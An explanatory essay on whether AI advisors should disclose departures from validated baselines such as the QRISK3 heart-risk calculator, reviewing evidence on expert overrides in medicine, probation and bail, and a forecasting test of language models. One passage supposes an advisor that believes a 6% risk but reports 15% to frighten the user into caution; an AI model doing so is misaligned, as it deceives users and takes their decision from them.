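# Should AI advisors disclose when their answer overrides a validated statistical baseline?

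## What a baseline is and what it means to depart from it

Many of the questions that people ask AI systems already have a tested answer. Medical researchers have built formulas that estimate a patient's chance of heart disease from age, blood pressure and other facts. Statisticians have counted how often released prisoners reoffend, and professional bodies publish guidelines on who should get which treatment. A baseline is an answer of this sort before anyone adds judgment to it. An AI advisor can come to a different answer, and the person who asked often can't tell that it has. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s about when an expert should set a formula aside, and what explanation an AI advisor owes that person is a new form of the same question.

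In a hypothetical case, a user describes their health to an AI advisor and asks how likely they are to develop heart disease in the next ten years. A validated calculator, given the same facts, puts the risk at 6%, but the advisor judges it to be 15% and gives the user that figure. Doctors usually consider treatment from 10%, so at 6% the user would probably get advice about diet and exercise, while at 15% they would probably get a prescription or at least discuss one.

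The case is close to ordinary practice in England. *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends that doctors use the QRISK3 calculator to estimate the ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease in people aged 25 to 84 who do not yet have it. NICE recommends offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to people whose estimated risk is 10% or more.

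### Calculators, base rates and guidelines

The case contains two kinds of baseline, the calculator's 6% and the guideline's advice to offer treatment from 10%. A calculator gives a probability for a person with certain characteristics, while a guideline recommends what to do. A base rate is cruder than a calculator's estimate. It is the frequency of an event in a reference class (the group of people or events to which one compares the case in hand). If 80 of every 1,000 people of the user's age and sex have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, the base rate is 8%. But everyone belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate. The user may also be a non-smoker, for example, or have a father who had a heart attack at 50. A calculator reduces this problem by using many characteristics at once, though its builders still had to choose which ones.

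Researchers can test whether one calculator or base rate is less accurate than another estimate by waiting ten years, counting the heart attacks and strokes, and seeing which came closer. They can't test "offer a statin from 10%" this way, because the recommendation also depends on how bad it is to treat someone who would have stayed well, compared with failing to treat someone who would have had a heart attack or stroke.

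*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ovarian tumor surgery to show how much a decision threshold can depend on a value judgment. Surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a common rule is to choose the advanced one when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. Surgeons who follow this rule accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumors for each one on a malignant tumor, so they treat the benefit of a needed operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations per needed one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two. Two surgeons could therefore agree on every patient's probability of cancer but disagree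 about who should have the advanced operation, and no follow-up data on the tumors would show that either was wrong.

The statin threshold also involves judgments of this kind. The evidence before the NICE committee showed that statins are cost effective below a 10% risk as well. The committee kept the threshold because only about half of the people who scored 10% or more had a prescription for cholesterol-lowering treatment, and it thought that raising that share would do more good than offering the drug to people at lower risk. Under the 2026 American guideline, as the American Heart Association summarizes it, doctors should recommend treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and may reasonably offer it from 3% after a discussion with the patient. A score of 6% is therefore below the NICE threshold but above the American one, although the percentages are not interchangeable because the Americans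 use a different calculator, PREVENT.

So if an advisor accepts the 6% and still suggests a statin, it is a mistake to call the suggestion "less accurate" than the guideline. The suggestion may be unwise, or it may suit a user who dreads a stroke and does not mind taking pills. It may not even be a departure. NICE states that its guideline is not mandatory, and it tells doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the person has an informed preference for one or if there is concern that the score is too low. Only the factual claims behind a recommendation can be inaccurate. For example, about 16% of people on high-intensity statins report muscle pain, but NICE says the drug is the likely cause in only around one in 12 of those cases. An advisor that steers a user away from statins because they "often" cause muscle pain has made a factual error that can be checked.

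### Measuring accuracy

Validation means testing a tool on cases its builders did not use. Suppose researchers fit a formula to 10,000 patients from one group of clinics and apply it, unchanged, to 5,000 patients from another. If it predicts 300 heart attacks and strokes among the 5,000 and 310 occur, it has passed one part of the test.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a risk calculator gives each of 1,000 people a 6% chance of an event within ten years, about 60 of them should have one. If 150 do, the calculator badly underestimates the risk for people like these, and an advisor that gave them all 15% was right on average.

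AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. If we randomly pair people who went on to have a heart attack with people who did not, a calculator with an AUC of 0.75 will have assigned the higher risk to the person who had the heart attack in 75 of 100 pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because only the order counts, a tool can have a good AUC even if its probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. An advisor that added nine percentage points to everyone's calculated risk would also have the same AUC as the calculator, but it would needlessly frighten many people.

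The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the user in the case has a heart attack, the calculator's 6% scores (1 − 0.06)² = 0.8836 and the advisor's 15% scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225. If the user does not, the calculator scores 0.0036 and the advisor scores 0.0225.

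One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which answer was better. If the user has a heart attack, whoever gave the higher number scores better, whatever their reasons. A hundred users with the same two answers would provide stronger evidence. If six of them have an event, the calculator's average Brier score is 0.0564 and the advisor's is 0.0645; if 15 do, the calculator's is 0.1356 and the advisor's is 0.1275. The advisor scores better when more than 10.5% of users have an event. The claim that departures from a baseline are usually less accurate needs this kind of comparison, with many departures scored on the same people as the baseline. Scores from different groups aren't comparable, because the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. Giving everyone the average rate scores 0.25 when half the people have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do.

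### How far to trust the word "validated"

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a successful test shows only that a model worked in one place, one population and one period. One example is EuroSCORE, which calculates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across more than 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it continued to rank patients by risk well, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85, but its calibration worsened. At the start of the period it predicted 5.6% mortality on average and 4.1% of patients died; by the end it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. A surgeon in 2011 who routinely quoted patients half of EuroSCORE's figure would have departed from a well-known tool and been closer to the truth.

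Heart-risk calculators also lose accuracy in new populations. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, published in the medical journal BMJ, warns that people can mistake "validated" for approval for clinical use, when many models that have gone through some form of validation still perform poorly.

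The 6% in the case still has value. The NICE committee judged that QRISK3 performed best among the tools tested in a British population, though it also agreed that no tool is very good at telling who will have an event and who will not. But calling a calculator "validated" requires saying for which population. NICE tells doctors not to use a risk calculator for people with type 1 diabetes or chronic kidney disease, partly because nobody had validated QRISK3 for them in a separate population. For these users, the calculator provides no baseline to depart from, but the guideline does, because it counts them as high risk. QRISK3 can also overestimate risk when fields are blank, so a number that an AI system gets by entering only the three facts a user mentioned is not really the calculator's answer.

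### Departure, override and silence

In the heart case, the advisor departed from the calculator by answering 15% instead of 6%. It also overrode the calculator if it ran QRISK3, got 6% and replaced that with 15%, but not if it estimated the risk from the user's description without consulting a tool. Either way, the user hears 15%, and the departure is silent if nobody mentions the 6%. A departure can be silent without any intent to hide the baseline, since the advisor may never have come across it.

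An advisor that has overridden a baseline already has the number and could report it, while one that has merely departed from a baseline would first have to find out that it exists. The difference also matters for the evidence, because a study in which doctors and a formula predict separately measures departures. To measure overrides, researchers must show the doctors the formula's answer and let them change it, and people may not do equally well under both conditions.

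A departure from the baseline is material when it is large enough to change what the user would reasonably do. The advisor's answer of 15%, against a baseline of 6%, is a clear example because it crosses the 10% threshold. An answer of 7% would also have departed from the baseline, but no sensible user would have acted differently because of it.

### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of this debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which contrasted two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical (or "actuarial") prediction a formula or table combines it. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology.

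Meehl gathered the studies that had tried both clinical and statistical prediction, between 16 and 20 depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his accounts of several. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 college freshmen by putting their high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further tests, a personal record form and an interview. Their predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, while the clerk's correlated at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences were not statistically significant, but the counselors did no better than the clerk despite having more information.

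Another of Meehl's studies suggests that this is because experts are better at picking out facts than at combining them. Skilled readers of social work cases rated specific features of each client's first interview, and a crude index built from their ratings predicted the client's later progress with a correlation of 0.52 in cases not used to build it. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity.

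Almost all of this concerns departures rather than overrides, since the experts and the formulas mostly worked separately. The exception is a study by Melton, in which 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the result was only of borderline significance. In the same study, weak predictors who were allowed to use the formula's table became as good as the strong ones. Later research has tested overrides far more thoroughly. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from the early results. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from severe mental illness, the clinicians' skill was often unknown, and some of the formulas had been fitted to the same cases used to test them.

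Meehl did not think that one should always follow the formula. In his best-known example, a professor's habits make a trip to the movies on a certain night very likely, but then one learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its builders may never have seen one in their data, yet when one occurs, it determines the outcome. The example is convincing because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and the effect on the professor's plans is nearly certain.

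Few reasons for departing from a heart-risk score are as good as a broken leg. Suppose the advisor raised the score's 9% to 15% because the user mentioned an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol. That reason comes close, since NICE tells doctors not to use a risk calculator for people with such a disorder. If the reason was that the user takes medicine for HIV or has recently given up smoking, there is a case for going higher, because NICE lists both among the circumstances in which calculators may underestimate risk. But the list gives no basis for choosing 15% in particular. If the reason was the father's heart attack, the advisor has counted the same fact twice, because QRISK3 already asks about family history. A user could find all three explanations equally persuasive.

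### Three duties that come apart

Disclosure could involve three duties. The advisor might have to say that its answer departs from a baseline. It might also have to give the baseline's answer, the 6%, and add a track-record statement, a sentence on how accurate such departures have been in the past.

One can accept that an advisor should flag a departure from the baseline without accepting that it should also give the baseline's number. Users may trust a bare number more than they should, as they would have with EuroSCORE's in 2011, and someone could reasonably prefer that the advisor mention the disagreement and send the user to a doctor who can run the calculator properly. The counterargument is that a user who learns only that another answer exists can do little with that information, while one who sees 6% next to 15% knows that the treatment decision depends on the difference.

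One can also agree that the user should see both numbers but object to the track-record statement. The record may come from a different kind of advisor and a different task. College counselors once did worse than an equation, but that is weak evidence about how an AI system compares with a heart-risk score. If the baseline is a guideline, a statement about accuracy may have no clear meaning. A general record also combines departures based on broken legs with those based on double counting, so a user with the inherited disorder who heard that departures are usually less accurate might discount the one they should heed. However, the user can't tell a broken leg from a hunch without help, and the advisor's confidence may not be a reliable sign. The past record of similar departures could then be the most useful thing to know, if someone has collected it for advisors of this kind.

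## How accurate human experts are when they override a tool

Probation and parole agencies are a good source of evidence on overrides because they keep both the tool's risk category and the officer's. An officer fills in a form about a person's criminal record, work, drug use and so on. The tool scores the form and assigns the person a risk category, which the officer may then change. A year or two later, arrest records show which category was more accurate.

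### Overrides in offender risk assessment

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight such tools, some for adults and some for young offenders. In the studies that analyzed overridden offenders separately, the tools' original categories had an AUC of 0.674 (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711). After the overrides, the AUC was 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646). Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance. The slight overlap between the intervals is a weak reason to doubt this drop, because both figures describe the same people and an unusual sample would tend to shift them in the same direction.

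Scoring the same overridden people before and after the override also keeps the people and their arrests fixed, so only the label changes. If researchers instead compared overridden people with everyone else, they could mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the overrides, because officers don't pick cases to override at random and a group of similar people is harder for anyone to rank. Researchers could also score the whole caseload before and after, but if officers change only one case in ten, the other nine would hide most of the effect.

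This comparison can make a justified override look like guessing. Suppose a tool spreads 100 people across its lower risk categories, and an officer who knows that all of them have just joined a violent gang moves every one to "high risk". Even if the officer is right and most of them reoffend, the AUC among these 100 people falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, because they now all have the same label and each tied pair counts as half right. To find out whether the officer was right, one has to check whether the people who were moved up reoffend as often as those the tool itself rated high.

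The largest of the studies, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), followed 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States for two years each. Their officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which adds up scores on 15 predictors to a total of 0 to 18 points and sorts people into four risk categories. Officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and almost always moved them to a higher risk category. About half of these were policy overrides, which the rules allow for certain classes of people, mainly those convicted of sex offenses. The rest were discretionary and required a full written justification from the officer. A supervisor had to approve every override.

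| Type of override | People | AUC of the PCRA's category | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offense overrides reduced accuracy the most. They put 93% of people in the top category, so an AUC close to 0.5 was almost inevitable, for the same reason as in the gang example. They are also weak evidence about expert judgment, because moving nearly everyone in a class to the top is closer to a blanket rule. The discretionary overrides are better evidence, and they lowered the AUC much less, from 0.67 to 0.63. If other agencies' overrides are a similar mixture, the fall of 0.08 in the 2025 review overstates how much individual judgment reduces accuracy.

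The arrest records suggest that officers were wrong to move people up, because most of the extra risk they saw was not there. Of the overridden people whom the PCRA had rated low risk, 7.0% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.7% of those it had rated low/moderate and 27.9% of those it had rated moderate. The original categories therefore sorted these people well. Among the 17,001 people whom officers moved to the top category, the rate was only 16.9%. Cohen and colleagues also matched overridden people with others of the same age, sex, race and court district who had similar PCRA scores. Their regression implies an arrest rate of roughly 40% for matched people who were in the top category without an override. They also summarize an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which found that overridden people reoffended about as often as others in their original category.

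Closer supervision may have prevented some of the arrests, which would mean the officers judged the risk correctly but appeared wrong because the supervision worked. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of categories. That doesn't answer the objection, because both sets cover the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate had to be the same. A better answer is that the arrest rates matched the original categories. To produce that match, supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

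The results from Ontario are similar. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used archived records of 40,539 people whom officers had assessed with the province's risk tool. Officers overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones. Override rates also varied with the person's gender, race and offense. Both teams had some conflict of interest, since Wormith received royalties from a related tool and Lowenkamp was the lead author of the paper on the PCRA's construction. Still, the two studies used different tools in different countries.

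Cohen and colleagues also review smaller studies. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy fell after overrides, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a Canadian sample of 3,646 adults, officers lowered the risk level more often than they raised it (144 times against 93), yet the AUC still fell among people whose level they changed. Excessive caution therefore can't fully explain the poor record of overrides.

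### When experts and formulas work separately

Far more research covers experts who departed from a formula without having seen its answer, as in the studies Meehl collected in 1954. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled later work on health and behavior and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close. "Experts rarely win clearly" is therefore a more accurate summary than "formulas usually win", which is a little too strong. The pattern did not depend on the type of task or on the experts' experience, but experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

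The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples in which experts and formulas predicted success at work or in education. The experts had either the same information as the formulas or more. Formulas still predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did.

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with a finding from earlier research. If a manager has rated hundreds of applicants, researchers can fit an equation to the ratings that captures how much weight the manager usually gives to the interview, the test and the résumé. The equation uses only information the manager had, yet it usually predicts performance better than the manager does. The manager may normally give the test a lot of weight but disregard it for one charming applicant, and on average such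 exceptions make the predictions worse. The part of an expert's judgment that a formula can't reproduce typically has little or no relation to the outcome, and an expert who overrides a good formula is relying largely on that part.

In criminal justice, many people believed risk tools were superior, but the quality of the older evidence was unclear. That concern prompted *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of nine earlier reviews. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* addressed part of the problem by including only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgments. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools predicted significantly better.

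The word "unstructured" in that title is important because many forensic psychologists use structured professional judgment, in which the assessor considers a fixed list of risk factors and then decides how dangerous the person is without adding up points. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which these final judgments predicted about as well as statistical tools. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always combine facts badly. Perhaps much of the assessors' accuracy comes from the list, which makes them consider the same things every time. But they are not overriding a number, so their success doesn't show that an officer who changes a PCRA category will do equally well.

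Evidence from emergency medicine is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that experts are usually less accurate when they depart from a tool. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, reviewed 18 years of research in a leading emergency medicine journal. They found 171 articles that evaluated a decision aid, ranging from a single laboratory test to a rule with many elements. Of the 131 articles that collected new data, only 15 compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgment. The researchers found six more comparisons elsewhere, and the aid was superior in two of the 21.

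ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018), an article in a magazine for emergency doctors, reports that doctors clearly did better in six of the other 19 and that there was no clear difference in 13. The two successful aids were the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries and a neural network for chest pain that was too unwieldy for wide use. Well-known aids such as the Alvarado score for appendicitis did no better than doctors, or did worse. According to the article, poor study design may explain some of the draws, and the untested aids could be better than the tested ones.

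Twenty-one comparisons are few, and they don't cancel out Grove and colleagues' much broader result. But they do show a flaw in the argument for disclosure. Validation by itself doesn't show that a doctor who disagrees with a tool is probably wrong, because researchers can validate a tool without comparing it with doctors, and most of these researchers made no such comparison.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

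An average can also hide large differences between experts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges receive a report with two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They often override the recommendation. The law allows them to consider only the risk of these two kinds of misconduct, so it is unusually clear what an accurate decision would be.

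Still, a judge may override the recommendation without disputing the score, because the judge is more or less cautious than the tool's designers. If a judge wants to release 80 of every 100 defendants and the designers would have released 90, the judge will detain ten more people than the tool recommends. To exclude this difference in caution, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If 13 of the 80 people the judge released missed court or were arrested again, but only 11 would have done so had the judge released the 80 with the lowest scores, then the judge chose worse, however strict or lenient one thinks bail should be.

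The gap in this example is about the size of the real one. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin.

These figures depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. To make that estimate, the researchers relied on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random. If a strict judge and a lenient judge receive similar defendants, the people whom only the lenient judge releases show roughly what would have happened if the strict judge had released them too. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The result held up when the researchers changed the extrapolation method and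 the definition of misconduct, so it deserves a good deal of trust, but it is less direct than counting arrests.

The good judges would have been very hard to identify from their behavior. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. So a defendant who is told only that most judges do worse when they override the tool may be badly misled about their own judge. That judge's own record would be more useful, and a court could compile it.

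### What doctors add to a score

An expert can be less accurate than a tool overall and still have information that the tool lacks. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract against the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within that time.

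At equal caution, the comparison we used for the judges, the doctors did slightly better than the score. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would have caught 99% of the patients who needed the hospital, as the doctors did, but it would have correctly sent home 19% of those who didn't need it, compared with the doctors' 24%. The doctors were right only 55% of the time overall, because they admitted 86% of the patients and only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home about 27 of every 100 patients who needed the hospital, while the doctors sent home one.

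Among patients with the same score, those whom the doctors admitted were usually more likely to need care than those they sent home, so the doctors must have noticed something that the score left out. But when Alur and colleagues added the doctors' decisions to the best prediction from the recorded facts, the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.144 to 0.136, was not statistically significant.

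They had more success when they looked for the kinds of patients for whom doctors' opinions were useful. They divided the patients into seven groups that a simple algorithm could not split any further. One policy left the decision to doctors in one group and automated it in the other six. It caught 97.4% of the patients who needed care and cut admissions among the other patients from 77.0% to 53.6%. Hospitals probably couldn't adopt it, since guidelines call for catching at least 99%. But it shows that an expert's overrides can be valuable for one kind of patient and add little for the rest, a difference that a single track record for all overrides would hide.

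A second study may make a stronger case for experts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Neither side was better overall. But in the 148 cases where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on a measure of correlation between predictions and the truth.

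That measure gives zero to anyone who says "yes" every time, so the standard was easy to beat. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The algorithms were therefore right about 106 of the 148, and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. The radiologists correctly cleared between 8 and 20 healthy patients and missed between 7 and 29 sick ones. They had information that the algorithms lacked, but a patient who only wanted the answer more likely to be right would have gained almost nothing by asking them. The study also took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, which may have favored the three being tested. On the other hand, those three had only the X-ray, and a doctor who can examine the patient may have more to add.

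### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The clearest difference is whether the expert knows something relevant that the tool doesn't. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts on record. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, so they must have made good use of information that was not on record. The others did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, as did the managers in the hiring research. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

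More than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides were things the PCRA already measures. Drug and alcohol problems were the most common reason, at 25%. Cohen and colleagues call counting these factors again double-counting. The advisor in the heart case would make the same error if it raised the score because of the father's heart attack. The officers may have felt that the PCRA gives drug problems too little weight. But that would be a claim about everyone with a drug problem, so it doesn't justify an exception for one person. Researchers can test the claim on past cases and change the formula if it is true. The officers had written out their justifications and had them approved, but their overrides still made the predictions worse. An advisor's reason for departing from the tool therefore isn't enough to show that the departure is justified. The listener needs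 to know whether the tool had already taken that reason into account.

Research in other fields fits this account, though not perfectly. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and another in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't apply to them, but they may also just be more confident.

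Feedback is a second possible difference, though the evidence for it is thinner. Practice alone does not seem to teach people when to override, since neither Grove and colleagues nor Angelova and colleagues found that more experienced experts did better. The feedback in these jobs is also lopsided. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out that the defendant was harmless, and an officer who moves someone up a category and then sees no arrest can credit the supervision. They do hear about releases that went wrong. After a hearing involving a different defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. An emergency doctor can often see a scan within hours, which may help to explain why doctors did relatively well in Schriger and colleagues' review.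 None of these comparisons varied the feedback, so its role is conjecture.

Some overrides aren't meant to improve accuracy. Many federal officers wanted to "err on the side of caution" with people convicted of sex offenses, though the arrest rate for this group after an override was below the average for everyone on supervision. Other officers moved people to a higher level because a condition such as location monitoring meant more work. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) analyzed the records of 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that overrides there come from a perceived gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it.

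Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency in borderline cases increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. This may be because judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm made the same one.

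Caution can be reasonable, as it was for the doctors who admitted patients they could have sent home, but it doesn't make the probability higher. If the advisor in the heart case believes the 6% but reports 15% to make the user take the risk seriously, it has given a false estimate, and the user can no longer decide how cautious to be.

Despite this record, Cohen and colleagues advise against forbidding overrides, though they want them to be rare. Officers who can't override the PCRA might adjust the answers on the form until it produces the category they want, or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than the category calls for. Their judgment would still affect the result, but nobody could tell where. When an officer overrides the tool openly, the tool's category and the officer's both stay on file. Without both, nobody could have calculated that discretionary overrides lowered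 the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63.

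## How accurate AI systems are when they depart from a baseline

Most of the officers, judges and managers in these studies would have predicted better by following the formula. An AI system might do even worse than they did, since nobody built it to estimate the risk of a heart attack. It might also do better, since it was trained on more medical text than any one doctor has read and can search for facts that the formula leaves out. To compare AI systems with people, we need to measure how much of a departure from the baseline to believe, because an advisor can correctly judge that the baseline is too low but raise the estimate so much that it ends up further from the truth.

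### The departure slope

Let b be the baseline's probability, d the departure (the advisor's answer minus b) and y the outcome (1 or 0). In the heart case, b is 0.06 and d is 0.09. A listener who hears both answers can move any share w of the way from the baseline to the advisor, which gives b + wd. Ignoring the advisor means w = 0, and following it in full means w = 1. If E[ ] stands for the average over many cases, the listener's Brier score is

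E[(y − b − wd)²] = E[(y − b)²] − 2w E[d(y − b)] + w² E[d²].

The first term on the right is the baseline's own score, so the other two terms are what the departures add to it. They depend on one ratio, the departure slope:

s = E[d(y − b)] / E[d²].

Given the slope s, moving a share w of the way from the baseline to the advisor's answer changes the score by E[d²] × (w² − 2ws), where a lower score is better. Following the advisor in full changes the score by E[d²] × (1 − 2s), which is an improvement only if s is greater than 1/2. The best share to move is s. If s is between 0 and 1/2, the departures contain information, but a listener who follows them in full does worse than one who ignores them. If s is zero or negative, the listener should stay with the baseline.

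In the heart case, the advisor's 15% is more accurate than the calculator's 6% if more than 10.5% of such users, the midpoint of the two answers, have an event. If 9% of them do, the slope is (9 − 6) / (15 − 6), or one third. The calculator's figure is then three points too low, so the advisor was right to raise it, but the advisor's own figure is six points too high. The best answer is 9%, which is still below the NICE threshold for a statin.

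An advisor can have a positive slope simply because the baseline is miscalibrated. The surgeon who halved EuroSCORE's figures in 2011 would have had a high slope without knowing anything about the patients, because EuroSCORE was overestimating everyone's risk. If the baseline is calibrated, an advisor that adds nine points to everyone's risk has a slope of zero, because outcomes match the baseline on average. To have a positive slope in that case, the advisor has to know something about which cases the baseline gets wrong.

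The formula also implies that if the advisor and the baseline have the same Brier score but sometimes disagree, the slope is exactly 1/2 and averaging their forecasts gives a better score than either alone. An advisor that only ties the baseline therefore still adds useful information.

### Tests against prediction markets

Prediction markets provide the best data for estimating the slope. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These markets cover a great many questions, which often resolve within weeks, and their prices are usually fairly well calibrated. Unlike a risk calculator, which uses a fixed list of inputs, a market price pools the judgment of people who follow the news, so it is probably harder to beat. An AI system that is less accurate than the market could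 therefore still improve on QRISK3.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four language models on questions that were still open when the test began in September 2026. Every two days, the researchers saved what four search services returned for each question. After the outcomes were known, the models read the saved results from one service in order and gave probabilities. They did not see the market price, so any difference from it was a departure rather than an override. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all released between the end of June and mid-September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stronger models by December.

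No model beat the market. On the last forecast for each of 144 questions, the average of the four models had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.176 for the market (lower is better). Blends of the two also scored worse than the market, at 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth.

Tao and colleagues do not report a slope, so we calculated one from their scores. Following the models in full worsens the score by 0.043, so E[d²] × (1 − 2s) = 0.043. Going halfway worsens it by 0.013, so E[d²] × (1/4 − s) = 0.013. Solving both equations gives E[d²] = 0.034 and a slope s of about −0.13. As a check, these values give a score of 0.179 for the blend with one-fifth model weight, which matches the published figure.

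The models' average typically differed from the price by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.034), and on the whole the outcomes didn't bear out any of that difference. If the market price was 50% and the models' average was 70%, the event happened slightly less than half the time. Rounding in the published scores could put the slope anywhere from about −0.22 to −0.07, and the uncertainty from having only 144 questions is probably larger, so the minus sign means little. The same calculation for all the forecasts, not only the last ones, gives +0.02, so both results are about zero.

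A betting test had a similar result. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five points, the researchers simulated buying $1 of the side the forecast favored, then selling two days later or when the next forecast was due. Each model's bets lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar. Fees accounted for some of the loss, but prices also tended to move away from the model's forecast.

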